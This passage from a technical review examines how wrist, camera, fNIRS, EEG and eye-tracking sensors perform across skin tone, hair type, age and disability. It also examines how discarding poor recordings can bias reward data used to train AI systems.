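These results suggest that a good modern watch on a still arm measures heart rate about equally well on light and dark skin, when it gives a reading at all. They do not settle whether the same is true during vigorous movement.

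### Body fat, movement and blood flow

Body fat weakens the pulse signal because arteries lie deeper and the skin has fewer small blood vessels. Kostrna and colleagues could study this better than skin tone because 25 of their participants had a BMI of 30 or more. Readings from people with more body fat agreed less well with the chest strap and erred more in one direction. But the average size of the error did not change significantly, and it was between 2.5 and 3.9 beats per minute for all four watches. Bent and colleagues found no effect of weight, BMI or body fat. If the simulations are right that obesity can remove more than half of the signal, heart-rate software seems to tolerate much of the loss.

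Movement is harder to tolerate because it can create a rhythm of its own. If a runner's heart beats 150 times a minute and her arm swings 110 times, the software may mistake the swing for the pulse and report 110. The reading then stays 40 beats too low for as long as she keeps her pace, so averaging doesn't remove the error. A weak pulse signal should make this mistake more likely, because the swing is stronger relative to it. Skin tone could affect accuracy in this way during exercise and not at rest, but the wrist studies have not tested this directly.

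Bent and colleagues found that typing, which moves the wrist only a little, increased the error in most devices, often nearly as much as walking did. This matters for any experiment in which people type or use a controller while a watch records their reactions.

Stiff arteries, narrowed blood vessels and cold hands all shrink the pulse. Fear does too, and McDuff and Kapoor trained their simulated car on that change, so the pulse signal they needed was weakest when the driver was most alarmed.

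### Pulse from video

Measuring a pulse is harder with a camera than with a watch, because a camera usually has no lamp of its own and the face can move freely. Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender*, combined three datasets with 417 videos of 73 people and compared several ways to extract the pulse. With CHROM, which uses a fixed formula to separate the pulse from other colour changes, the average heart-rate error was between 2.1 and 4.2 beats per minute for skin types I to V and 13.6 for type VI.

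The figure for type VI comes from four videos of two people, so something particular to those two might explain the gap. Both were in a dataset of people doing tasks meant to provoke emotions, and facial movement could have added to the error. The recording conditions alone are unlikely to explain the gap, though, because most of the type IV videos came from the same dataset and type IV had the lowest error of any type.

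Nowara and colleagues also tested a neural network trained on example videos to find the pulse. The table gives the signal-to-noise ratios of the network and CHROM in decibels.

| Method | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | −10.4 |
| CHROM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

For type VI, the pulse was about 60% as large as the noise with CHROM and 30% as large with the network. The network's training data probably explains the difference, since it came from 25 people, none of whom had type V or VI skin. The camera, the lighting and the skin cannot explain it, because both methods used the same videos.

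Other evidence, however, suggests that neural networks can reduce the gap between skin types. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, cite a study by Dasari and colleagues in which the error of older, formula-based methods rose from 5.2 beats per minute for types I to III to 14.1 for types V and VI, while the error of neural networks rose from 6.0 to 9.5. These figures are second-hand, and Bondarenko and colleagues misquote Nowara's results elsewhere, giving the error for type III as the error for types I to V. If the figures are right, a network can reduce the gap or widen it, which may depend on the faces it was trained on.

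Studies of camera-based pulse readings mostly use videos of light-skinned faces. Bondarenko and colleagues examined 100 studies that used public video datasets. The UBFC-rPPG dataset appeared in 26% of them, PURE in 17% and COHFACE in 11%, and all three consist mainly of White participants. Fewer than 5% used BP4D+, one of the more diverse datasets. Many datasets do not record skin tone, so the team had to estimate it roughly from ethnic labels.

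Lighting can add to the problem. A camera records a limited range of brightness, and very dark or very pale skin can fall outside it, which hides the tiny colour changes that each heartbeat causes. More light would help with dark skin but could overexpose pale skin. Near-infrared cameras depend less on skin tone, but Nowara and colleagues caution that the pulse signal is weaker at those wavelengths, so movement disturbs it more. Lighting and cameras also varied between their three datasets, and they could not fully separate the effects of these differences from those of skin type.

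### Beat timing and pulse size

Besides heart rate, a decoder can also extract the variation in time between beats from a pulse. This variation usually decreases under stress. It is commonly measured with RMSSD, the root mean square of the differences between successive intervals.

Suppose a watch places each beat with a random timing error of 15 milliseconds. For a heart that beats once a second, the heart rate over a minute depends only on the times of the first and last beats, so it is wrong by about 0.02 beats per minute. RMSSD depends on the timing of every beat. A beat placed too late lengthens one interval and shortens the next, and if the errors are independent,

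measured RMSSD = √(true RMSSD² + 6 × timing error²)

A person whose true RMSSD is 30 milliseconds when calm and 15 under stress would have measured values of about 47 and 40. Although the timing errors average to zero, they raise both RMSSD values, like an offset, and roughly halve the difference between them, like a low gain. A decoder trained on people with clean signals could classify this person as calm both times.

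Bent and colleagues found no differences between skin types in the accuracy of RMSSD and similar measures. They tested only one device, the Empatica E4, and only at rest, after its software had removed doubtful beats. With seven to ten people of each skin type and a strict significance threshold to allow for many comparisons, the test could reliably detect a difference between two types only if it was about two standard deviations or larger. The result is weak evidence that no gap exists. Mulholland and colleagues mention three studies that found worse performance on dark skin but did not measure heart rate. One, by Puranen and colleagues, examined beat-to-beat monitoring.

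Pulse size, which McDuff and Kapoor used as a reward, is also sensitive to noise. Suppose alarm shrinks the pulse from 10 units to 6, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 2. A decoder that compares one calm beat with one alarmed beat gets the order wrong about 8% of the time. If only 20% of the light gets through, the pulse shrinks from 2 units to 1.2 with the same noise, and the decoder is wrong about 39% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It would need to average 25 beats of each kind to get back to 8%, which may take longer than the fright lasts.

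*Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography* reports that pulse size and signal-to-noise ratio both fell as pigment increased in artificial fingers. None of the wrist studies in the table compared pulse size across skin tones, so it is unknown how much this affects a decoder of real reactions.

Bent and colleagues found that the watches' heart rates also lagged behind the ECG by 0 to 43 seconds, and that in some recordings the lag changed over time. A lag hardly affects an hourly average, but it could lead a learning system to attribute a person's alarm to whatever the robot did half a minute after the real cause.

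## Hair, skin and discarded brain recordings

A watch can often average a noisy pulse signal over a longer time, but brain recordings can fail more completely. An EEG electrode that never reaches the scalp picks up almost no brain activity, and an fNIRS detector that receives hardly any light records mostly its own noise. Researchers usually delete such recordings, and if too little data remains, they drop the person from the study.

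Software typically checks each channel (one electrode in EEG, or one pair of light source and detector in fNIRS) and rejects those below a quality threshold. Researchers then remove anyone who has lost too many channels. These losses depend partly on hair and skin, so they can bias the sample as well as shrink it. Hair and skin matter much more with some devices, and on some parts of the head, than others.

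### How hair blocks light and lifts electrodes

In fNIRS, light must pass through the hair and skin twice, entering and leaving the head. *Modality-level obstacles and initiatives to improve representation* explains that black hair weakens the light more than blond, grey or light brown hair, and that all hair weakens shorter wavelengths more. An fNIRS device needs two wavelengths to estimate oxygen, so a channel can become useless even if only the shorter one is too faint.

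Hair texture causes a separate problem. Dense, coily hair can keep the sensor from reaching the scalp or staying in place, according to *Developing Best Practices for Inclusion in fNIRS Research*. Coarse hair also tends to return to its natural shape, as *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* notes, so hair pushed aside by a researcher may slide back under the sensor a few minutes later.

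Losing light mainly makes the measurement noisier. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 units of light, brain activity lowers this by 1%, and the detector's own noise is 1 unit. The response is 10 units, ten times the noise. If hair absorbs 99% of the light, the detector receives 10 units and the response is 0.1 units, a tenth of the noise. The change is still 1%, so averaging enough repetitions would give the right value. But matching the original precision would take 10,000 repetitions, or about 55 hours at one every 20 seconds, so deleting the channel is the only practical choice.

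EEG depends on good contact between electrode and scalp. It uses no light, so the colour of hair and skin should not matter. *Hair me out* describes how thick or curly hair makes it harder to get the conductive gel to the scalp. Many children's caps leave only a centimetre or two between electrode and scalp, too little for thick hair or raised braids, according to *Fostering inclusion in EEG measures of pediatric brain activity*. Researchers check the contact by measuring impedance, the opposition to a small electric current between electrode and skin. When impedance is high, interference from movement and nearby electrical equipment can drown out the brain's signal, which is only a few millionths of a volt.

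### Light through 115 heads

In *Quantifying the Impact of Hair and Skin Characteristics on Signal Quality* (2024), Yücel, Anderson and colleagues measured how these traits affect fNIRS in 115 people, mostly young adults. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2025 as *Quantifying the impact of hair and skin characteristics on fNIRS signal quality*. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint, and some may differ in the journal version.

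The team measured skin pigment on the inner forearm, on a scale from 0 to 99, and photographed the hair under magnification. A cap then recorded from the forehead, the side and the back of the head. Because the device brightens its lamps when little light returns, the team divided the light reaching each detector by the brightness of the lamp. The result shows how much light the head lets through, but it overstates the loss that remains after the device has brightened its lamps.

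Between people near the two extremes of skin pigment, the light fell by a factor of 5 on the forehead, 26 on the side of the head and 11 on the back. For hair colour, the factor was 15 on the side and 147 on the back. Each comparison covers only one trait, so some of the apparent effect of skin may come from hair, and vice versa.

The team also fitted a model that considers several traits together. Its coefficients imply the following shares of light remaining when one trait changes and the others in the model stay the same:

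| Change | Forehead | Side | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin 20 points darker | 66% | 40% | 46% |
| Hair one category darker, such as brown to black | No hair | 51% | 39% |
| Each hair 10 micrometres thicker | No hair | 69% | 36% |

Pigment has a larger effect under hair, which is odd because skin should absorb roughly the same share of light everywhere on the head. The model leaves out how curly the hair is, so the estimated effect of pigment may partly be an effect of curl. If so, the forehead gives the best estimate of the effect of skin alone. The model also appears to treat each channel as an independent observation, although channels on the same head are correlated, so its estimates are probably less certain than they appear in the preprint.

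The Tufts group's headband sits on the forehead, where pigment has its smallest effect. Pigment is therefore probably not the main reason the group's decoders failed on new people, though it could still have made them less accurate for a participant with very dark skin.

Sex and age mattered too. Women's foreheads let through about 2.4 times as much light as men's, perhaps because women's skulls are thinner. The backs of women's heads let through about half as much light as men's, and the team suspects this is because of longer hair and styles such as ponytails. The model did not include hair length or style. Older people tended to have stronger signals, even on the forehead.

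#### Careful fitting and better detectors

The researchers recorded each participant twice at rest. Before the first recording, they spent less than a minute wiggling the sensors into place. Before the second, they pushed hair aside with cotton-tipped applicators, added gel where necessary and watched the signal as they worked. They judged contact by how closely the heartbeat matched across the two wavelengths, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score rose from 0.89 to 0.95 on the forehead, from 0.78 to 0.90 on the side and from 0.63 to 0.76 on the back.

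Careful fitting helped most where contact was worst, but the back of the head still scored lower after careful fitting than the side did after a quick one. The light reaching the detectors rose by about 19% on the side and did not change significantly elsewhere. Moving hair aside does not change the effect of skin pigment.

Better detectors can recover signals from more channels. The team gave each person a score from 0 to 1 that combined skin pigment with the colour, curl and thickness of their hair. It counted how many channels would have a signal at least 100 times the detector's noise level. The sensitive detector in the table is close to the one the team used. The weaker one is 20 times as noisy, and the team estimated its results by raising the noise level in the calculation, without testing it on people.

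| Hair-and-skin score | Share of all channels | Usable, sensitive detector | Usable, weaker detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15–0.30 | 10% | 100% | 98% |
| 0.30–0.45 | 32% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.45–0.60 | 41% | 97% | 74% |
| 0.60–0.75 | 9% | 91% | 65% |
| 0.75–1 | 8% | 89% | 50% |

The choice of detector hardly matters for people with the lowest scores, but those with the highest lose one channel in nine with the stronger detector and half with the weaker one. With the weaker detector, the highest-scoring group would also supply about 5% of the usable channels a decoder learns from, instead of 8%, and the lowest-scoring group would supply 12% instead of 10%.

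#### Does pigment shrink the response?

Melanin might also lower the gain, but Yücel and colleagues provide some evidence against a large effect. They measured the change in blood oxygen over the part of the brain that controls movement while participants squeezed a rubber ball. Skin pigment had no significant effect on the size of the response. The response was smaller in participants with thicker hairs and larger in those with darker hair, which is hard to explain by absorption alone.

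The team had already removed the noisiest channels, so the result applies only to recordings that passed the check. It fits their view that, in this kind of fNIRS, pigment mainly lowers signal quality rather than biasing the reading. If so, most people whom the sensors read badly are more likely to be excluded than to have their readings distorted.

### When a person fails the threshold

Yücel and colleagues lost only 5% of their channels. In *Evaluating the reliability of functional near-infrared spectroscopy data*, Kelly, Bortfeld and colleagues (2026) used the same model of device on students in Berkeley who were solving reasoning puzzles. Their average recording had 16 bad channels out of 46, or 35%. The two studies' caps covered different parts of the head, but Kelly's team also used a stricter rule. Yücel's team required only enough light, while Kelly's required a clear heartbeat in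 at least 70% of the checks. A pass rate such as 89% of channels therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the sensor.

Of the 80 students who did well enough on the puzzles, Kelly and colleagues dropped seven for poor signals. In an exploratory analysis, students with red or black hair had about 11 more bad channels than those with blonde hair and five more than those with brown hair. Students with brown skin had about 11 more than those with fair skin, but the groups were small, so this difference could be due to chance. Hair curl and coarseness did not predict bad channels, perhaps because few students had the most tightly curled hair or because the researchers had time to move the hair aside.

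Kelly and colleagues dropped any student whose number of bad channels was more than one standard deviation above the sample average, so each student's inclusion depended on the rest of the sample. (They give the limit as 27, although the average and standard deviation they report would put it at about 25.) Suppose a student with black hair has 22 bad channels. In a sample with an average of 16 and a standard deviation of 9, the limit is 25 and she stays. In a sample with more blond students, the average might be 12 and the standard deviation 7, which would lower the limit to 19 and exclude her for the same recording. A rule like this is most likely to exclude people whose hair or skin is unusual among the participants.

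Some later analyses were more selective. The team used only the 36 students with no more than eight bad channels to study how activity in different channels rises and falls together. To test whether results were stable over two to four weeks, it invited back only students with good recordings, and 26 came. The patterns of shared activity between channels were quite stable within each person, with an average correlation of about 0.7 between the two visits. This is encouraging for fNIRS, but it may not hold for people whose first recordings were worse.

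In the same study, the team could keep all 73 students in the analysis by averaging each student's good channels within a brain region. The resulting pattern of connections closely resembled that of the 36 students with the best recordings. For this purpose, the stricter rule had excluded about half the students with little benefit.

### The incentive to exclude

In a San Diego experiment published in 2024, researchers turned nobody away. They recruited 32 people, mainly through an online advertisement, and recorded 61 sessions with a high-density fNIRS headset that had more than 3,000 channels. If they could not get a good signal after 20 to 30 minutes of adjusting the headset, they recorded the session anyway. In each trial, the participant imagined tapping two fingers of the left or right hand for two seconds, and a decoder predicted which hand. Random guessing would be right half the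 time.

Afterwards, the researchers scored the signal over the brain's movement areas in every session. A cluster of sessions scored close to zero, and they set the threshold just above it. This lenient rule still classed 27 of the 61 sessions as poor.

| | Sessions recorded | Sessions above the threshold | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White participants | 33 | 25 | 24% |
| Other participants | 28 | 9 | 68% |
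| Share from participants who were not white | 46% | 26% | |

People with longer, darker or denser hair had poorer signals. Age was the strongest predictor, and people over 50 had much better signals than people under 30, probably because their hair was thinner and greyer. The researchers calculate that age, ethnicity and sex together account for nearly 60% of the variation in signal quality. However, they analysed each trait separately and added the results, which counts some of the variation twice if, for example, the older participants were more often white. They also treated repeated sessions from one person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

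About half the participants came back for further sessions, and all but one of them stayed on the same side of the threshold each time. If this headset fails to read someone, that person will therefore probably be missing from every dataset collected with it, even if they return for more sessions.

A decoder trained on other people was right 59.1% of the time on the usable sessions and 49.9% of the time on the poor ones, the same as guessing. Its accuracy was 54.7% with all 61 sessions in both training and testing. Adding the poor sessions to the training data made the decoder worse on the usable ones.

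A developer with these results has an obvious reason to discard the poor sessions, since reported accuracy then rises from 54.7% to 59.1%. But little of that rise comes from a better decoder. The 49.9% probably comes from the decoder trained on every session. If so, that decoder was right about 58.5% of the time on the usable sessions, and removing the poor sessions from training improved accuracy by only about half a point for the people who remained. The other four points or so come from no longer counting the people for whom the decoder fails.

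Developers have an incentive to exclude people who are hard to record, even if they aren't prejudiced. Fitting a headset for half an hour costs money, the resulting data make the decoder slightly worse, and including the person lowers the published score. A developer can avoid all three by recruiting people who are easy to record, giving up on a fitting early, or setting a higher threshold for signal quality.

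If the decoder supplied a reward for an AI system, its users could end up with a policy that most of them do not want. Suppose 100 people watch a robot, and the sensors work poorly on 46 of them. In this group, 80% prefer slow movement, compared with 30% of the other 54 people, so 53 of the 100 prefer it overall. If the threshold cuts the first group's share of the data from 46% to 26%, as in San Diego, support for slow movement in the data falls to 43% and the robot learns to move fast. If the two groups had the same preferences, the exclusions would not change the result.

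The people in the first group need a sensor that can read their signals. Keeping their poor recordings would include them in the data but give them no influence on the reward, because the output of a decoder that is only guessing carries no information about what they want.

The San Diego task was an unusually hard test because the sensors sat over hair, in rigid tiles that nobody could adjust individually, and two seconds of imagined movement produce a faint signal. With a forehead sensor and a longer task, researchers should have to discard far fewer people's recordings. The participants also described their own hair, and some had let it grow during the pandemic.

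### EEG on coarse and curly hair

In *Novel Electrodes for Reliable EEG Recordings on Coarse and Curly Hair* (2020), Etienne, Laroia and colleagues warned that most EEG equipment does not suit the coarse, curly hair common among people of African descent, and that researchers may discard the poor recordings that result. Science News Explores reports in *Brainwaves of people with coarse, curly hair* that a standard electrode on unbraided curly hair could have an impedance of 615 kilo-ohms, when a good signal needs less than 50. Impedance fell to 22.6 kilo-ohms with the hair in cornrows and a new clip that the team designed to fit between them.

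Braiding alone did little to lower impedance. In a pilot with eight people, cornrows cut it by 18%, while cornrows with clips cut it by 95%, according to Massive Science. An 18% cut would bring 615 kilo-ohms down to about 500, which is still ten times too high. So a laboratory that asks participants to restyle their hair for an ordinary cap may put them to a lot of trouble and get a poor recording anyway.

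Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues published a larger test in November 2026, *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles*. They recorded 17 adults with tightly coiled hair, using both an ordinary cap and electrodes anchored in the hair. With the cap, 20% of electrodes failed to connect to the scalp, compared with 0.1% of the anchored ones. Impedance also rose more over the session with the cap, so a recording that passed a check at the start could have worsened by the end.

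Each person tried both systems on the same day, so the gap must come from how the cap fits the hair rather than from differences between people's brains or behaviour. However, the team was testing its own invention. It also had no comparison group with straight hair, so the 20% does not measure how much worse the cap works on coiled hair than on other hair.

Fakorede, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, found almost no racial gap in the amount of data lost. They compared 17 white adults with 17 adults from other racial groups, matched by sex and similar in age. Participants listened for unusual sounds, first sitting and then standing, while wearing electrodes with flexible prongs that part the hair. The team lost 8.3% of the data from the white participants and 9.9% from the others, a difference that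 chance could easily explain.

This result is encouraging, but the paper's title overstates it. The second group included six Asian participants, and only nine of its members had textured hair. The cap had eight electrodes, most of them along the middle of the head. The researchers also talked to participants beforehand about hair products and how to leave the scalp exposed between braids. A standard 64-electrode cap without such preparation could give a very different result.

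The test for "equivalent" quality was also generous. The team measured the random error in each person's average brain response and counted the groups as equivalent if they differed by less than 1.64 microvolts. That limit came from the middle of the range of errors that other researchers had reported for healthy adults, so a group with one and a half times the usual error could have passed. The data-loss figures are better evidence that the equipment worked for both groups.

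Together, the two studies suggest that whether people's hair excludes them from EEG depends mainly on the choice of electrodes and the time spent on preparation. If this is right, robots that learn from error-related potentials would benefit, but neither study measured that signal.

The usual alternative is to use special electrodes only for the people who need them. However, *Inclusive electroencephalography practices for Black and Muslim participation* notes that researchers are unlikely to mix two systems in one experiment because the hardware may differ. If each group wore a different system, a decoder could mistake a difference between electrodes for a difference between people.

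### What published studies leave out

Few papers report enough to show whether any of this affected the results. *Demographic reporting and phenotypic exclusion in fNIRS* is an audit of 177 papers with human participants, from three optics journals and two neuroscience journals. By its percentages, about 155 of the papers gave the participants' sex or gender. Nine gave hair type, three gave skin pigment and three gave race or ethnicity. Reporting did not seem to improve over time.

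Only 69 of the papers, or 39%, mentioned whether the researchers had excluded anyone. Eight of these mentioned hair, and four gave it as the main reason for exclusion. None gave skin tone as the main source of a noisy signal. Most used general descriptions, such as noisy data or a poorly fitting cap, for problems that may or may not have involved hair.

The audit concludes that fNIRS research "unequivocally" excludes people for curly and dark hair, but its evidence supports a narrower claim. The four papers cited thick, dense, dark or plentiful hair, and none of the explanations the audit quotes mentions curls. The audit also could not compare exclusion rates between groups, because too few papers reported who their participants were.

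The make-up of study samples is an even less direct guide. Fakorede and colleagues cite a review of 700 EEG articles in which 78% of participants were white. According to the fNIRS audit, Black people make up 13% of the US population but 7% of participants in brain-imaging studies funded by the National Institutes of Health. The second figure includes methods such as MRI that need no contact with the scalp, so hair cannot be the whole explanation. Distrust of medical research, distance from universities and how researchers advertise their studies probably account for part of both gaps.

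To separate these causes, researchers would have to record hair and skin tone for everyone who comes to the laboratory and report them for everyone whose data they keep. The San Diego team recorded ethnicity and hair for all its participants, which is why the fall from 46% to 26% is known. If it had turned people away on arrival, the usable sessions would have looked like an ordinary sample that happened to be mostly white.

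## Eye tracking errors and lost gaze data

An eye tracker, like an EEG cap, can lose a person's data. It can also report that she looked at one thing when she was looking at another, and nothing in the recording will show the mistake. This matters if an AI system uses gaze to work out what a person was reacting to.

### How a tracker finds where someone is looking

A laboratory eye tracker shines an infrared lamp at the eye and estimates gaze from the position of the dark pupil's centre relative to the lamp's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye. When the eye turns, the pupil moves further in the image than the reflection does. A small head movement shifts both together, so using their relative position removes much of its effect.

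Calibration converts this measurement into a position on the screen. Suppose a woman's pupil is 6 pixels to the left of the reflection when she looks at a dot 10 cm left of the screen's centre, and 6 pixels to the right when she looks at a dot 10 cm right of it. Each pixel then corresponds to about 1.7 cm of screen. If her pupil is later 3 pixels to the right, the software places her gaze 5 cm right of the centre. Real trackers use more dots and fit a curve in two dimensions, but they are also sensitive to small errors. In this example, an error of a third of a pixel would shift the estimated position of her gaze by more than half a centimetre.

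Many things can cause an error that small. A narrow eye opening or a drooping lid can hide the reflection or part of the pupil. Lashes that point downward can cross the pupil's edge, and software may mistake mascara for the pupil. Glasses add reflections, and some lens coatings probably absorb infrared light. An air bubble under a contact lens can split the reflection into several, so the software jumps between them.

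Iris colour affects eye tracking because the software needs contrast between the iris and the pupil. In infrared light, a blue iris probably contrasts less with the dark pupil than a brown iris does. If so, darker pigment would help the tracker, although it weakens the signal in pulse sensors.

Webcam trackers have no infrared lamp. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* describes WebGazer, the most widely used webcam tracker in behavioural research. It finds the pupils in ordinary video and calibrates itself from mouse clicks, because people usually look where they click. Other systems use a neural network to estimate gaze direction from a picture of the eyes or face.

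### Accuracy, precision and data loss

**Accuracy** is how close the recorded gaze is to the true gaze. Researchers measure it as the angle between a target the person is looking at and the average recorded position, so a smaller angle means better accuracy. This offset can vary across the screen and over time. **Precision** is how closely repeated readings agree while the eye is still, so it reflects noise. **Data loss** is the share of readings that are missing or invalid.

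Eye trackers that rely on the pupil are off by about 0.5° however precise they are, according to Hooge, Hessels and colleagues in *Eye tracker calibration*. Averaging more readings therefore makes the result steadier but not more accurate. One reason for the error is that a change in pupil size can look like a change in gaze direction, as Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues (2026) discuss in *The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7*. Pupils widen with arousal as well as in dim light, so a strong reaction could shift the recorded gaze.

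The reported rate of data loss depends on how researchers count it. Suppose a tracker should give 120 readings a second, or 7,200 in a minute, but delivers only 6,000 and marks 300 of those as invalid. The loss is 5% of the readings delivered, but 21% of the readings expected.

Virtual-reality headsets can lose data in both of these ways. *Eye Tracking Signal Quality Evaluation* (2026) reports interruptions of more than a tenth of a second on the Meta Quest Pro and single skipped pupil readings on the HTC VIVE Focus Vision. The Quest Pro also marked some readings as valid while participants had their eyes closed, as instructed. This kind of loss is harder to detect because neither way of counting would include those readings as lost.

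Some data loss is normal, since blinks alone can account for up to about 10% of a recording. But even short gaps can change what the data seem to show. If a 600-millisecond look has a 100-millisecond gap in the middle, software may record two looks of 250 milliseconds. Niehorster and colleagues warn that a difference in data quality between younger and older children can therefore look like a difference in how they pay attention. The same error could affect a reward model that used how long people look at things, for any group whose eyes are harder to track.

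### Whose eyes are harder to track

Nyström, Andersson and colleagues (2012), in *The influence of calibration method and eye physiology on eyetracking data quality*, tested 149 students at Lund University without screening out anyone who might be difficult to record. The students rested their heads on a support and looked at 13 targets before and after reading for 6 to 19 minutes. The table shows each trait's effect on error and noise, calculated from the coefficients of the team's statistical model. It compares contact lenses and glasses with no visual aid.

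| Trait | People | Error | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact lenses | 35 | 37% larger | 22% smaller |
| Glasses | 12 | No clear effect | 51% larger |
| Downward lashes | 8 | 31% larger | No clear effect |
| Blue eyes | 114 | No clear effect | 14% larger |
| Mascara | 38 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Noise was lower with contact lenses because the operators put the camera slightly out of focus to merge any split reflections into one. Contact lenses also reduced the amount of valid data, which implies that typical data loss rose from about 4% to 6%.

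A trait with "no clear effect" may still increase error. Error was an estimated 22% larger for people who wore glasses, but there were only 12 of them, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6% smaller to 60% larger. The team also assigned students who looked difficult to track to its two most experienced operators, which probably made the effects of these traits look smaller than they would be elsewhere.

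An experiment published in 2014 compared an eye tracker's results across ethnic groups, with the tracker mounted near the screen. The researchers recruited 71 people who could see the screen without glasses and kept their heads in place with a chinrest. The table shows the results under the best conditions.

| | Asian (22 people) | African (26) | White (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 12.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
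| Average error | 0.91° | 0.57° | 0.61° |
| Noise | 0.15° | 0.11° | 0.11° |

The researchers attribute the Asian participants' results to narrower eyes, which can hide the reflection. This is plausible, but they did not measure anyone's eye opening, so the comparison cannot separate eye shape from other differences between the groups. The evidence for the differences is also weak, because none quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance across all three groups together, although the difference in error came close.

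The average loss may reflect a few complete failures rather than a small loss for everyone. In a group of 22, one person whom the tracker cannot follow at all adds 4.5 percentage points to the average. The error statistics cover 68 of the 71 people, so three apparently gave no usable readings for that comparison. If the tracker worked worst for those three, the average errors leave out the people with the biggest problem.

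The researchers recommend that future studies preferably recruit people of one ethnicity. That would reduce noise in an eye-movement experiment, but using the same approach to train an AI system on people's reactions would exclude everyone else.

Disability can prevent eye tracking at the calibration stage, before recording starts. *Assessment of Gaze Fixations and Shifts in Children with Cerebral Palsy* reports successful calibration for 84.6% of the children, compared with 92% to 100% of typically developing children in other studies. Success did not depend on how severely a child's movement was limited. People with nystagmus, whose eyes move back and forth involuntarily, cannot hold their gaze on a calibration dot, so the software cannot reliably match an eye position to the dot.

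Groups can differ in data loss even when their accuracy is similar. *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control* compared children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and found a statistically significant difference in data loss. The average right-eye error was 0.62° with ADHD and 0.58° without it, a difference that chance could explain.

### How much depends on the equipment

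Camera position can matter more than a person's anatomy. In the experiment with 71 people, the tracker captured far less than half of the data when participants sat 50 cm away, although the manufacturer's stated range was 50 to 80 cm. This loss affected all three ethnic groups and was much larger than any difference between them. The chinrest also made tracking easier than it is in ordinary use. Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2017), in *What to expect from your remote eye-tracker when participants are unrestrained*, warn that accuracy and data loss get worse when people can move freely.

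The model for the Lund study implies that errors were about 27% smaller when students pressed a button during calibration to confirm that they were looking at each dot than when software decided. Contact lenses changed the error by about as much. Reading changed it more. The average error was 0.23° larger afterwards, probably because people had moved. The operator least familiar with the equipment got the least accurate recordings, despite having only students who looked easy to track.

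A device's settings can cause tracking problems that seem to come from a person's eyes. *Pediatric eye movement-based perimetry* describes a tracker that at first could not follow many children's eyes, perhaps because their eyes were watery and their pupils large. Reducing the infrared light solved the problem, but ordinary users cannot change that setting. A clinic with the same device might have concluded that these children were impossible to test.

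The effects of anatomy and equipment cannot be separated completely, because each depends on the other. An eyelid that hides the reflection from one camera angle may leave it visible from another. The Lund results are the best evidence here that eye traits have their own effect, because the team used one type of tracker and accounted for the calibration method. That effect could be much larger or smaller on another tracker.

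### Webcams and neural networks

Webcams can record many more people than laboratory trackers, but much less accurately. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of autonomous vehicles* compares a laboratory tracker used with 16 participants, which had an average error of 0.25° to 0.5°, with webcam tracking of 1,276 people online, which had an average error of 4.17°. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (Lau and Kasneci, 2026), a review of 40 studies, gives 3° to 4.5° as the typical webcam error. Recorded gaze also tends to cluster near the centre of the screen. This is a form of low gain, because a look towards the edge moves the recorded position less than it should.

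Lau and Kasneci also analysed recordings of 205 people made through the commercial platform RealEye. People with shorter sessions and more detected fixations (moments when the gaze stays in one place) got better quality grades, and grades also varied with operating system. The number of fixations may be a cause or a result of recording quality, since software detects fewer fixations in a poor recording. The operating system result suggests that differences between groups could partly come from their computers.

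RealEye publishes its own comparison of eye tracking error by apparent skin tone, based on 5,375 webcam sessions. The median error was 5.3% of the screen's diagonal for White people and 9.1% for Black people. On a laptop with a 40 cm diagonal, seen from 60 cm away, these errors equal about 2.0° and 3.5° of visual angle. The median error was about 70% larger for Black people, though the company calls the differences between groups "modest". Software assigned people to the groups, and the company removed outliers before comparing them without reporting how many came from each group. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of lighting or webcam quality.

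*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan, 2026) tested five neural networks that estimate gaze from images. All five were trained on Gaze360, a dataset in which about 60% of the images show White people and 7% show Black people. On test images from the same dataset, the networks' average errors were 9.8° to 10.7° for White people, 10.2° to 11.4° for Asian people and 10.7° to 12.3° for Black people. On a second dataset, four of the networks had errors 0.4° to 4.4° larger for Black people than for White people. The fifth had errors of about 40° for everyone, though they were slightly smaller for Black people.

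All five networks showed a gap on Gaze360, so the gap is probably not a quirk of one network's design. But the significance tests treated each image as independent even though many images show the same person, so the results are less certain than they appear. Akgül and colleagues also caution that lighting may have differed between groups. When they duplicated images of the smaller groups until every group had the same number, the gap between Black and White people shrank from 1.5° to 1.1° for one network and grew from 0.8° to 1.5° for another. Because duplicates add no new faces, this does not show whether a more diverse dataset would help.

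### A real reaction, the wrong answer

An error's distance on the screen is the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of the error angle. At 60 cm, an error of 3° is 60 × tan 3° = 3.1 cm.

| Tracker | Error | Distance on a screen 60 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tracker | 0.25–0.5° | 0.3–0.5 cm |
| Webcam | 3–4.5° | 3.1–4.7 cm |
| Neural network, Gaze360 images | 10–12° | 11–13 cm |

In *A study on the impact of different components of a traditional webcam-based gaze-tracking algorithm*, Blakey, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2025) report an error of 2.26 cm for their own method and 3.42 cm for WebGazer. A short word on a screen is often about 1 cm wide, so neither method could reliably measure how long a reader looks at each word, which is one of the features in the gaze-based reward models.

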